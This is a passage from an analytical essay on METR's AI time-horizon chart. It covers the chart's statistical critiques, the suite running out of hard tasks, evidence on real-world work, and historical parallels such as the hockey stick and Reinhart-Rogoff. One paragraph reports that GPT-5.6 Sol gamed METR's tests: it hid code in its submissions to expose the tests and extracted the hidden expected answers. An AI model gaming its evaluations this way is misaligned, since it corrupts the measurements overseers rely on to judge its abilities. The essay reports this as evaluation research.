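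| Leave out published tasks and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min | 8 months |

Nearly every change makes the horizon shorter, so METR's headline figures for the newest models are probably too high. Barry warns against relying on the noise correction, which is very uncertain. But even the harshest combination of changes amounts to a delay of only eight months, and the resulting horizon for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, is still just inside METR's published interval. He considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions. It can move a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

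The 80% horizon is less well supported. Kwa notes that METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very hard tasks. Barry found that other reasonable curves could double it. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of less than a minute, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. Some tasks are far harder for AI than others that take people equally long, and Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a task 4.7 times longer. These hard tasks lower the 80% horizon if it must hold for a task picked at random. Barry replied that his own version of this kind of analysis gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's figure was so low because it included tasks whose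 human times METR had only estimated.

The 80% success rate is closer to what a user would want, but the number of minutes attached to it depends more on the statistician's choices. This is a problem for officials who prefer the 80% figure because it sounds cautious, as the *International AI Safety Report* did.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They instead estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes a person, using one flexible curve for all 26 models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Within the flat stretch, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 3 minutes.

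As a result, equal distances on METR's chart do not always represent equal progress. It took much less improvement to raise models' horizons from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested their estimates on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting, and the estimates outperformed a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the GPT-4 generation. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

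Nguyen and Fithian nevertheless do not dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results supports it. They estimated each model's ability directly from its passes and failures, without converting it into human time. After they rescaled these estimates to fit the chart's axis, the points matched METR's almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's line therefore appears to track ability closely even where its values in minutes are wrong.

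Their account also answers the suspicion that the logistic curve produces the trend by itself. METR calculates each horizon without using the model's release date and adds the dates only when it plots the horizons, so the regular growth over time comes from the models' results.

The reanalysis does more damage to the chart's main attraction, its scale in human hours. If the chart tracks ability well, then hours are a convenient way to express ability, but the conversion was poor in one region and could be poor in another. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising evenly beyond that point. If difficulty flattens again, horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement in the models, and if it rises steeply, horizons could stall while the models keep improving. A forecast of month-long tasks assumes both that ability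 keeps growing at its past rate and that the relationship between ability and hours stays the same.

### Is the curve already bending?

The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential curve, and most technologies eventually slow down. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the slowdown may have begun. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-curve that rises ever faster until a turning point and then levels off, to the horizons of 15 leading models, and estimated the turning point at 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

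The two figures are less decisive than they look because they compare unlike things, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They measured errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 10% miss on a model with a horizon of nearly three hours counts for more than completely missing both versions of GPT-4 and every model before them. A curve fitted in minutes therefore mostly describes the last year or two, while METR's gives the doublings of 2020 as much weight as those of 2025.

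METR replies that a logistic curve is a poor choice while growth shows no sign of slowing. When the data cover only the left half of the curve, tiny changes in them can move the predicted ceiling enormously. The reply is sound, although Ge and colleagues dispute that growth shows no sign of slowing, so settling the matter required results from later models.

Later measurements have ruled out the simple sigmoid. Growth on a sigmoid starts to slow at half the curve's final height. The fitted curve reaches that point in June 2025, when the best models had time horizons of between an hour and a half and two hours on the original suite, so it implies a ceiling of three to four hours. The data that Ge and colleagues used end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. A month later, METR published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was above the ceiling, though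 its wide interval left room for doubt. The estimate for Opus 4.6, which followed in February 2026, was about 12 hours, and the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was also above the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues' second version is harder to dismiss. They treated a model's capability as the product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve. These are the underlying language model and reasoning, the training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. They estimated that the first curve reached its inflection point in November 2024 and that the second would do so in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's published results for its 228-task suite end in May 2026, too early to test this forecast.

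This version's reasoning does not depend on the exact dates. Ge and colleagues proved that when several S-shaped technologies multiply one another, and each matures after the last, the total can look exponential for a long time and then flatten once the final one matures. On this view, extending METR's line assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements as large as reasoning. They have done so for several years, but METR's data cannot guarantee that they will find another.

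### How far the line can be extended

Moss reached a similar conclusion without predicting a slowdown. He fitted four growth paths to METR's results up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. One was exponential, two were faster than exponential, and one levelled off. All four described the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. On the path that levelled off, models almost never reach a one-month horizon. Kwa objected that Moss had left out models from before 2023, which might rule out some of the paths. Moss added them and found that all four still fitted about equally well.

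Kwa makes the same point about forecasts on his own side of the debate. Many people expect growth to eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do everything a person can would have no upper limit on task length. The AI Futures Project builds this idea into its forecasts with a number that sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. Little data exists for estimating this number, and Kwa reports that changing it alone can move the forecast arrival of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

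A small change in doubling time has a large effect because it compounds. Suppose a forecast depends on ten more doublings and the next one takes seven months. If each of the others also takes seven months, the ten will take just under six years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they will take less than four years, and if each takes 10% more, they will take more than nine. The first two or three doublings would look nearly the same in all three cases, and METR's measurements are too noisy to show the difference.

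Kwa still stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and by the straight-line projection of a one-month horizon in about 2030. The projection needs more caution, because most of the errors in METR's data would move a date by months, or by two years at worst, while the assumption about future growth can move it by decades. An official planning around the chart can reasonably accept that growth has been rapid over the past six years and expect rapid growth to continue for the next few doublings. A deadline in the 2030s depends mainly on a view about future research, so more precise human baselines would do little to make it more certain.

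## Does the chart hold for real work and for the newest models?

Even with perfect human times and the right curve, METR's chart would cover only tasks that a program can score, and it could not measure models that can do much longer tasks than those in the suite. The first limit raises the question of external validity, which is how well a result on test tasks holds for work outside the test. The second leads to saturation, which is when the best models pass so many of the suite's tasks that its scores no longer separate them. Both limits became pressing in 2026, when AI companies began to publish figures on their own staff's use of AI and the best models outgrew METR's suite.

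### Messier tasks and stricter judges

Kwa and colleagues tested whether their trend holds for messier work. They scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as novelty, scarce resources or surroundings that change while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier half of the tasks but improved about as fast on it as on the tidier half, which is reassuring for anyone who relies on the slope. However, no task had more than eight of the 16 features, and writing a good research paper would have at least nine by the same scoring, so the comparison covers only the tidier end of real work.

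Real work also has to meet a stricter standard than automatic tests. A programmer who wants to change an open-source project submits a pull request, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared this standard with automatic tests on 18 real tasks from two large projects. METR drew one attempt per task at random and judged whether a project could accept it without substantial extra work. The agents of early 2025 often wrote code that worked but couldn't be used as it stood, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. The study shows that this problem exists, but 18 tasks are too few to measure its size.

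In March, METR (2026) ran a larger study in which four maintainers from three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI. Their approval rate was 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the automatic tests, according to a summary on the programmers' site daily.dev. Maintainers sometimes reject good human work too, so METR used their verdicts on human-written changes as a baseline. After that adjustment, the agents did about half as well as their benchmark scores suggested. The maintainers complained of poor code quality and damage to other parts of the software, and some of the code that passed the tests did not do its main job.

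Rejections on this scale can shorten a horizon by much more than half. If maintainers rejected a quarter of a model's passing work at every task length, a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a typical curve of success rate against task length would drop to a horizon of 27 minutes. If they rejected half, the model would have no 50% horizon, because it would fail more than half the time even on one-minute tasks. So no single conversion factor turns METR's horizons into horizons for usable work.

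The March study also found weak evidence that the agents' work was improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the automatic tests. If so, the gap affects the chart's slope as well as its level, and the effect on the slope matters more to a forecast than the 24 points do.

### METR's trials with working programmers

METR has also measured directly whether AI helps people work faster. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers of large, mature open-source projects. Each brought about 16 issues from their normal work, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one, according to a write-up by the conference organiser AI Engineer. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). METR estimated at the time that the best models had time horizons of about an hour, so a model could pass hour-long tests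 and still slow down an expert who knew the code.

That result is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither interval rules out a small slowdown.

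METR thinks the true gain was larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI probably helped most. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. METR now calls this trial design unreliable. The design fails because the tools became useful, so it is wrong to quote the 19% slowdown as a verdict on current AI. The follow-up does not provide a dependable figure for a large speed-up either.

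### Naam's comparison with OpenAI and Google

The day after METR's November update, the author and investor Ramez Naam published the most direct criticism of the chart's external validity. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on the chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The measure is the length of real internal task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. METR's chart had no reliable values for the newest models, so Naam used estimates derived from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). He also compared the internal figures with the original *AI 2027* scenario.

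| Forecast of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal figure | Multiple of Google's internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from ECI for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimate from ECI for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last row uses an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the OpenAI figure behind the 33-fold ratio as an adjusted 16 minutes.

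Naam drew the OpenAI data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how coding agents are changing the company's research. Another OpenAI figure allows a rough check. The company's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A smooth curve through that point and 80% at 16 minutes gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The two figures are compatible, and Naam's few minutes are less damning than they sound, because agents that reach 80% only on quarter-hour tasks still complete nearly half of these much longer ones.

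In September, an earlier OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration*, had announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This does not contradict the 16-minute figure, because a system can do some tasks of that length without doing most of them, and OpenAI gave no success rate. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its newest models, supports Naam's general point. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although AI had begun to automate some parts of the work.

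One objection Naam lists to his own argument is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. This applies most to the largest ratios, because the estimate of 26.7 hours extends the link between the ECI and METR's horizons beyond the range METR could measure. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times its 80% horizons, so 26.7 hours at 80% would mean 107 to 160 hours at 50%. METR's November update put recent leading models at about a working week, or 40 hours. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore mainly evidence against extrapolations from the chart, while the ratios of 33 and 41 are closer to a test of METR's own measurements.

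Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Until Anthropic publishes the data, outsiders cannot tell whether it is far ahead, and Naam reasonably asks the companies to compete on openness.

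The remaining objection is that employees sometimes ask for things nobody could do with the information given, whereas METR removes such tasks from its suite when it finds them. Even a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. If one task in ten is impossible, the model must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon drops to about five minutes. If one in five is impossible, no model can reach 80%, however capable it is.

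A further difference may explain more of the gap than any of these. OpenAI's task lengths appear to be the times its own researchers would need, while METR times people who are new to the project. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers to repair METR's internal software. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, a job that takes an insider 16 minutes would take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost five hours, and Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to between about twofold and sevenfold. METR's comparison involved only a handful of repairs, so the size of the effect is a guess, but it does show that part of the gap comes from whose time each organisation counts.

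If the gap were constant, it would matter less to policy than its size suggests, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. Real work would lag METR's trend by about three years if horizons double every seven months, or by a year and a half if they double every 3.6 months. A three-year delay would change what a government should do this year, but it would not remove the case for preparing.

Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and Faisal reports that the gap had roughly tripled since June. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's line rises by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6 in four or five months. Even if OpenAI's agents had not improved, the gap with that line would not have tripled. Part of the widening must therefore come from forecasts steeper than METR's trend.

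The internal figures may also understate improvement. Staff who come to trust an agent give it harder work, and OpenAI said in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. A horizon measured on the tasks employees delegate can therefore stay flat while the agents improve. A few months of data from one company is not enough to distinguish this effect from a real slowdown. Naam has good evidence that METR's hours overstate what agents reliably do at work today, but much weaker evidence about how fast that is changing.

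### How the suite ran out of hard tasks

When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores cluster just below the maximum. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that saturation of METR's measure shows up in the confidence interval instead. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model passes and some that it fails. With too few failures, the data can't rule out much higher values, so the upper end of the interval rises sharply. It was a little over twice the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 and more than five times the estimate for Opus 4.6.

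By then few hard tasks were left in METR's suite. It had 19 that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Before its March correction, METR estimated the model's horizon at 14 and a half hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved that estimate to eight hours or to 20. In January Cotra had predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March she raised her guess to over 100 hours, and doubted that her colleagues could build software tasks long enough to check it.

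Longer tasks are expensive because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt them. One attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, so ten such tasks with three attempts each would cost at least $240,000. Lee expects that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

A deeper problem, according to Cotra, is that hours measure difficulty less well as tasks get longer. Several people cannot usefully share the debugging of one failed test, but a month-long project usually splits into parts, and a project of several years almost always does. A long project may then be little harder than the shorter tasks that make it up. Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring the calendar time that a large team would need instead. That would preserve the link with difficulty, but a minister would find it harder to picture than one person's working week.

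### Six months without a reliable value

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In August its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time-horizon estimate. METR has limited staff and publishes only estimates it is confident in, so it warned readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

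Cheating also made one model's horizon hard to measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to expose the tests that METR would use to mark it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

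By the autumn, the chart was a poor guide for an official who had relied on it. The last leading model with an informative published interval was Opus 4.6, from February. Extending its 12-hour time horizon by nine months gave about 29 hours at the long-run pace and 68 hours at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Including the uncertainty in the starting point widened the range to between 13 hours, from the low end of METR's interval and the slower pace, and more than 370 hours, or over two working months, from the high end and the faster pace. A government might treat a model with a 13-hour horizon as a useful tool and one with a 370-hour horizon as an emergency.

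Other evidence appeared in those months, but each item had a weakness. The evidence for OpenAI's research intern was the company's own claim about its product. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and in July Kwa (2026) used this figure to infer that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total effective output. The inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with it.

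Throughout this time, the chart could not show whether progress had slowed. A model's absence could mean that METR lacked time to test it, that the model had passed too many tasks or that it had cheated. None of these is a sign of stalling, and the last two tend to go with greater ability, so a sceptic would have been wrong to read the lack of new dots as a plateau. An advocate who claimed that AI had gone "off the chart" would have had no better evidence of acceleration, because a saturated test suite cannot distinguish a model slightly beyond its limit from one far beyond it.

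### The update of November 2026

METR resumed measurement on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a suite with much longer tasks. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month pace. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, growth at the old pace would not have reached 40 hours until February 2027.

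The update shows that progress on tasks of this kind had continued, which was still unclear after the summer. It also counts against Ge and colleagues' second model, in which the trend levels off from about July 2026.

The 3.6-month doubling time is less certain than the finding that growth continued. METR estimated how long most of the new tasks take people instead of timing them, and these estimates may again exaggerate the longest tasks most. If true length rises only as the 0.8 power of measured length, as in the earlier example, the doubling time would be four and a half months. That is still much faster than seven months, so an official can believe that growth has sped up without planning around the exact number.

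METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on these. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, but the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

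The way companies train their models gives a reason to expect such a gap. They have improved coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. This works best where a program can check the answer at once. METR's original suite also needs answers that can be checked this way, so its tasks come from the kind of work that training improves most. The slope of the chart may therefore overstate progress on work that nobody can check quickly, such as choosing a research direction.

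The new results do not show how large that difference is. Faisal concludes that AI is improving "far slower" on work without checkable answers, but METR has too few judgment tasks to estimate a rate of improvement. On the evaluation-design task, METR's staff rated the models of a year ago "clearly below the bar" and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These ratings show progress within a year, but they have no units and cannot be converted into a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

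This matters for the narrow version of the policy argument, in which the chart is used as a warning that AI will speed up AI research. Research requires coding, which METR can measure in hours, and decisions about what to try next, which it can't measure that way. An official who wants to know when AI could take over the whole process now has a fast doubling time for coding but only a handful of staff ratings for those decisions.

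## What happened to earlier policy arguments that rested on one chart?

By November 2026, within 20 months of first publishing its chart, METR had corrected it, run out of hard tasks and rebuilt the task suite. The policy arguments that use the chart are too recent to show how such changes affect them. Three older cases offer more evidence: a graph of past temperatures, an economics paper's average growth rate for indebted countries, and OpenAI's 2018 chart of the computing power used to train AI. In each case it matters what the chart or figure showed, which policies relied on it, what critics found wrong, how much of it held up and whether the policies then changed.

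### The hockey stick

Thermometers have covered enough of the world to give a global average only since about 1850. To estimate earlier temperatures, climate scientists use proxies, which are natural records that vary with temperature, such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. They compare each proxy with thermometer readings from the years when both exist, then apply that relationship to earlier years. In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined proxies from many places to estimate Northern Hemisphere temperatures over six centuries, and a year later they extended the estimate to a thousand years. Their graph slopes gently down from about the year 1000 to the 19th century and then climbs steeply, like the shaft and blade of a hockey stick. They concluded that the late 20th century was the warmest part of the millennium, and that the 1990s were probably the warmest decade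 and 1998 the warmest year.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, featured the graph prominently in its 2001 report. Many people then took it as definitive evidence that humans were causing the warming, according to the National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006). The graph was a temperature record, so it could show that recent warmth was unusual but not what caused it.

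Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set emission limits for rich countries, in December 1997. Mann's first hockey stick paper appeared four months later, so the graph can at most have helped persuade some governments to ratify the treaty. Critics still thought a great deal of policy depended on the graph. In 2006 three statisticians, Wegman, Scott and Said, reviewed it for the chairman of a US House committee. Their *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the 'Hockey Stick' Global Climate Reconstruction* described the IPCC's 2001 report as a strong justification for the protocol.

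### The error in the tree-ring analysis

Stephen McIntyre, who worked for a mineral exploration company, and the economist Ross McKitrick found a mistake in how Mann and his co-authors had combined their tree-ring records. The North American data for the years from 1400 came from 70 sites, and Mann's team condensed these records with principal component analysis, which replaces many series with a few weighted combinations. The first combination, called the first principal component, captures as much of the variation in the data as possible, so records that vary a lot get large weights.

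Statisticians normally measure a record's variation from its own average over the whole period, here 1400 to 1980. Mann's team measured it from the average for 1902 to 1980 alone. A short formula shows why this matters. If a record has the average m and the statistician measures from some other value c, then

average of (x − c)² = variance + (m − c)²

The last term is zero when c equals m. When a record's 20th-century average differs from its long-run average, the term is positive and makes the record look more variable than it is. At Sheep Mountain in California, the two averages differed by 1.6 standard deviations, with the 20th-century average higher. In units where the record's true variance is 1, its apparent variance becomes 1 + 1.6², or about 3.6, although Mann's team also rescaled the records, which changes the exact figure. The method therefore gave extra weight to any record shaped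 like a hockey stick.

McIntyre and McKitrick (2005), in *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance*, measured the effect by running the method on random numbers. They generated 10,000 sets of 70 artificial records that had no trend but drifted from year to year as tree rings do. The first component had a hockey-stick shape in 15.3% of the sets with the usual calculation, and in more than 99% with the calculation that Mann's team had used. In the real data, Sheep Mountain received over 390 times the weight of the least-weighted site. Fifteen sites, all with bristlecone pines or the closely related foxtail pines, accounted for 93% of the variance in the first component.

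These pines were a poor choice to be weighted so heavily. Their growth had sped up since the 19th century, and some researchers attributed this to the fertilising effect of extra carbon dioxide rather than to warmth. McIntyre and McKitrick also calculated that the estimate for the 15th century failed standard tests of statistical significance.

### What survived the correction

Other researchers confirmed the mistake. Huybers (2005) reproduced McIntyre and McKitrick's statistical results in *Comment on “Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance”*, but also raised questions of his own. Wegman and colleagues called McIntyre and McKitrick's criticisms "valid and compelling". The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, convened a separate panel at the request of another House committee. That panel also found that the method biases the shape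 of the result and advised against using it.

The council's panel nevertheless concluded that the mistake had little effect on the final graph, because researchers who did not use principal components got similar curves. The faulty component was one of 22 inputs to the estimate for the early 15th century. The IPCC later put the effect at about 0.05°C, as quoted in *Hit somebody! (The hockey song)* on the climate blog Hot Topic. Thermometers show about twelve times as much warming, 0.6°C, during the 20th century.

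The panel was more concerned about the graph's dependence on a few trees. Before the 16th century, the reconstruction relied heavily on data from the Great Basin in the western United States, where bristlecones grow, and the published margins of error were too narrow. The panel had high confidence that the last decades of the 20th century were warmer than any comparable period in 400 years. Because of these problems, however, it found the same claim for a thousand years only "plausible", and it had even less confidence in the statements about the 1990s and 1998. Wegman and colleagues said that Mann's analysis could not support those two statements at all.

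By 2006 several other teams had published reconstructions, and most looked broadly like the original. Wegman and colleagues doubted that this agreement was strong evidence. They found that many of the same proxies appeared repeatedly in 12 major reconstructions, so they expected the results to be similar. The National Research Council partly agreed. It noted that so little data exists from before 1600 that different teams sometimes used the same records, so their results were not fully independent.

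For the last four centuries the panel had better evidence, including temperatures measured down boreholes. Heat from the surface spreads slowly into the ground, so temperatures at different depths preserve a blurred record of past warmth, which scientists can reconstruct using the physics of heat flow. This method uses neither bristlecone pines nor principal components, so problems with those can't affect it. The lengths of mountain glaciers, some of them known from old paintings, provide another check. The panel's confidence was high for exactly the centuries in which methods with different weaknesses agreed.

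Later work also strengthened the longer-term claim. The IPCC's 2007 report cited 14 reconstructions, ten of them covering at least a thousand years, according to an article on Encyclopedia.pub. In 2021, the IPCC included a 2,000-year graph with the same general shape in the first figure of its summary for policymakers.

### Did the case for human-caused warming depend on it?

The case for human-caused warming depended very little on the graph. The National Research Council's panel said the primary evidence was measurements of rising greenhouse gases, thermometer records, calculations of how much heat those gases trap, and climate models. It added that the scientific consensus would not change substantially if the world had been as warm a thousand years ago as it is today. Satellite measurements of the sun's output, for example, do not depend on medieval temperatures, and they have shown no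 increase since the late 1970s that could explain the recent warming.

A warm medieval period would not be clearly reassuring. Changes in the sun and in volcanic activity were small during the last two millennia. If they caused large swings in temperature, the climate responds strongly to small disturbances, and carbon dioxide would also warm it more.

The graph's critics agreed that it was not essential. Wegman and colleagues wrote that Mann's results were "essentially irrelevant to the consensus on climate change", since thermometers already showed the warming. Jay Gulledge of the Pew Center on Global Climate Change told the same House committee that the evidence of human influence would be no weaker without the graph (*Congressional Testimony of Jay Gulledge*, 2006).

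Climate policy did not track the graph's reputation either. The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, when the graph was most famous. The treaty came into force on 16 February 2005, four days after McIntyre and McKitrick's paper appeared.

The damage was mainly to the public debate. In June 2005 the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Mann and his co-authors to demand their data, computer code and a list of their funding. It then called a hearing on the graph for July 2006, which it announced in *Subcommittee to Hold Global Warming Hearing*. Henry Waxman, a Democrat who considered the hearing a delaying tactic, said it was only the committee's second on global warming since 1995. Michael Burgess, a Republican, denied in his opening statement that there was any consensus on human-caused warming, according to the committee's record. Supporters of climate policy had to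 spend a rare hearing defending the graph, even though their case was strong without it.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's 90% threshold

The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt* in 2010, when many governments had borrowed heavily to get through the financial crisis. They grouped data from 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009 by public debt as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. They reported that average growth differed little among the groups with debt below 90% of GDP, but was −0.1% in the group above 90%. The result seemed to give finance ministers a firm limit for public debt.

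Supporters of austerity, meaning spending cuts and tax rises to reduce deficits, used the number to argue their case. LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity*, an article by the economist Robert Pollin, names the American congressman Paul Ryan, the British chancellor George Osborne and the European commissioner Olli Rehn among those who cited the paper. Pollin is one of the paper's main critics, so he has some reason to stress its importance. But Osborne did use the 90% figure in a lecture in February 2010, three months before he took charge of the British budget.

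Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, tried repeatedly to reproduce the result and failed. His teachers, Pollin and Michael Ash, at first assumed he had made a mistake. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet at the start of April 2013, and he found that a formula had left out five of the 20 countries. In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) recalculated average growth above the threshold as 2.2%.

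| Public debt as a share of GDP | Average growth, as published in 2010 | Average growth, recalculated in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 30–60% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 60–90% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% |

The spreadsheet formula lowered the average by only about 0.3 percentage points, although the World Economic Forum's guide attributes the −0.1% to it, as many news reports did. Most of the difference came from leaving out some available years for three countries and giving every country the same weight, two decisions that Herndon and colleagues also criticised.

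New Zealand shows how the two decisions combined. Its debt was above 90% of GDP in five of the years covered, and its growth in those years averaged 2.6%. Reinhart and Rogoff left out four of those years and kept only 1951, when growth was −7.6%. Britain spent 19 years above the threshold, with average growth of 2.4%. The average for the two countries is −2.6% if each country has equal weight, but (19 × 2.4 − 7.6) / 20, or 1.9%, if each year does.

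Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error at once but defended the rest. They said that the missing years were not yet in their data set when they wrote the paper, and that they had weighted countries equally so that a few long episodes would not dominate the average. The principle is reasonable, since 19 years in one country are not 19 independent tests of what debt does. For a similar reason, METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another. But when one bad year in New Zealand counts as much as two decades in Britain, the average mostly reflects that year.

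They also pointed out that their paper had reported medians, which a single extreme country hardly affects, and that median growth was only about one percentage point lower when debt exceeded 90% of GDP. The recalculated averages show the same gap, 2.2% against 3.2%. The corrected figures therefore still show that heavily indebted countries tend to grow more slowly, but they no longer show a sudden drop to zero growth. Other economists had reported thresholds near 90%, but they used data from many of the same countries and years. In 2014 Andrea Pescatori, Damiano Sandri and John Simon of the International Monetary Fund found no debt level above which growth over the following years fell sharply.

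Even the remaining gap does not show that debt slows growth, because slow growth also raises the debt ratio. If a country owes 85% of its GDP and a recession shrinks GDP by 6%, the ratio rises to 90.4% without any new borrowing, and the country enters the high-debt group.

The correction took away a respectable number that supporters of austerity had cited, but there is no clear sign that it changed a budget. Austerity continued in Britain, where Osborne announced another £11.5 billion of cuts in June 2013, two months after the correction. The European Commission gave France and Spain two more years to reduce their deficits in May 2013, but this may not have been a response to the correction. Spain had already received an extra year in 2012, and economists at the International Monetary Fund had been warning since October of that year that cuts were hurting growth more than forecasters expected.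 Governments also had reasons for austerity that predated the paper, including pressure from lenders and a European debt limit of 60% of GDP agreed in 1992.

### OpenAI's chart of training compute

AI policy had a famous exponential chart before METR's. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez plotted it for the largest training runs since 2012 and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months. It had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition program, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, whereas it would have grown sevenfold at the pace of Moore's law. They argued that as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities". People now draw much the same conclusion from METR's chart.

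The trend slowed soon afterwards. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at that rate would quickly become unaffordable. Researchers who repeated the analysis with data up to 2022 got a doubling time of 5.7 months, or a little over fourfold growth a year. That is close to Epoch AI's figure and well below the more than elevenfold annual growth on OpenAI's chart.

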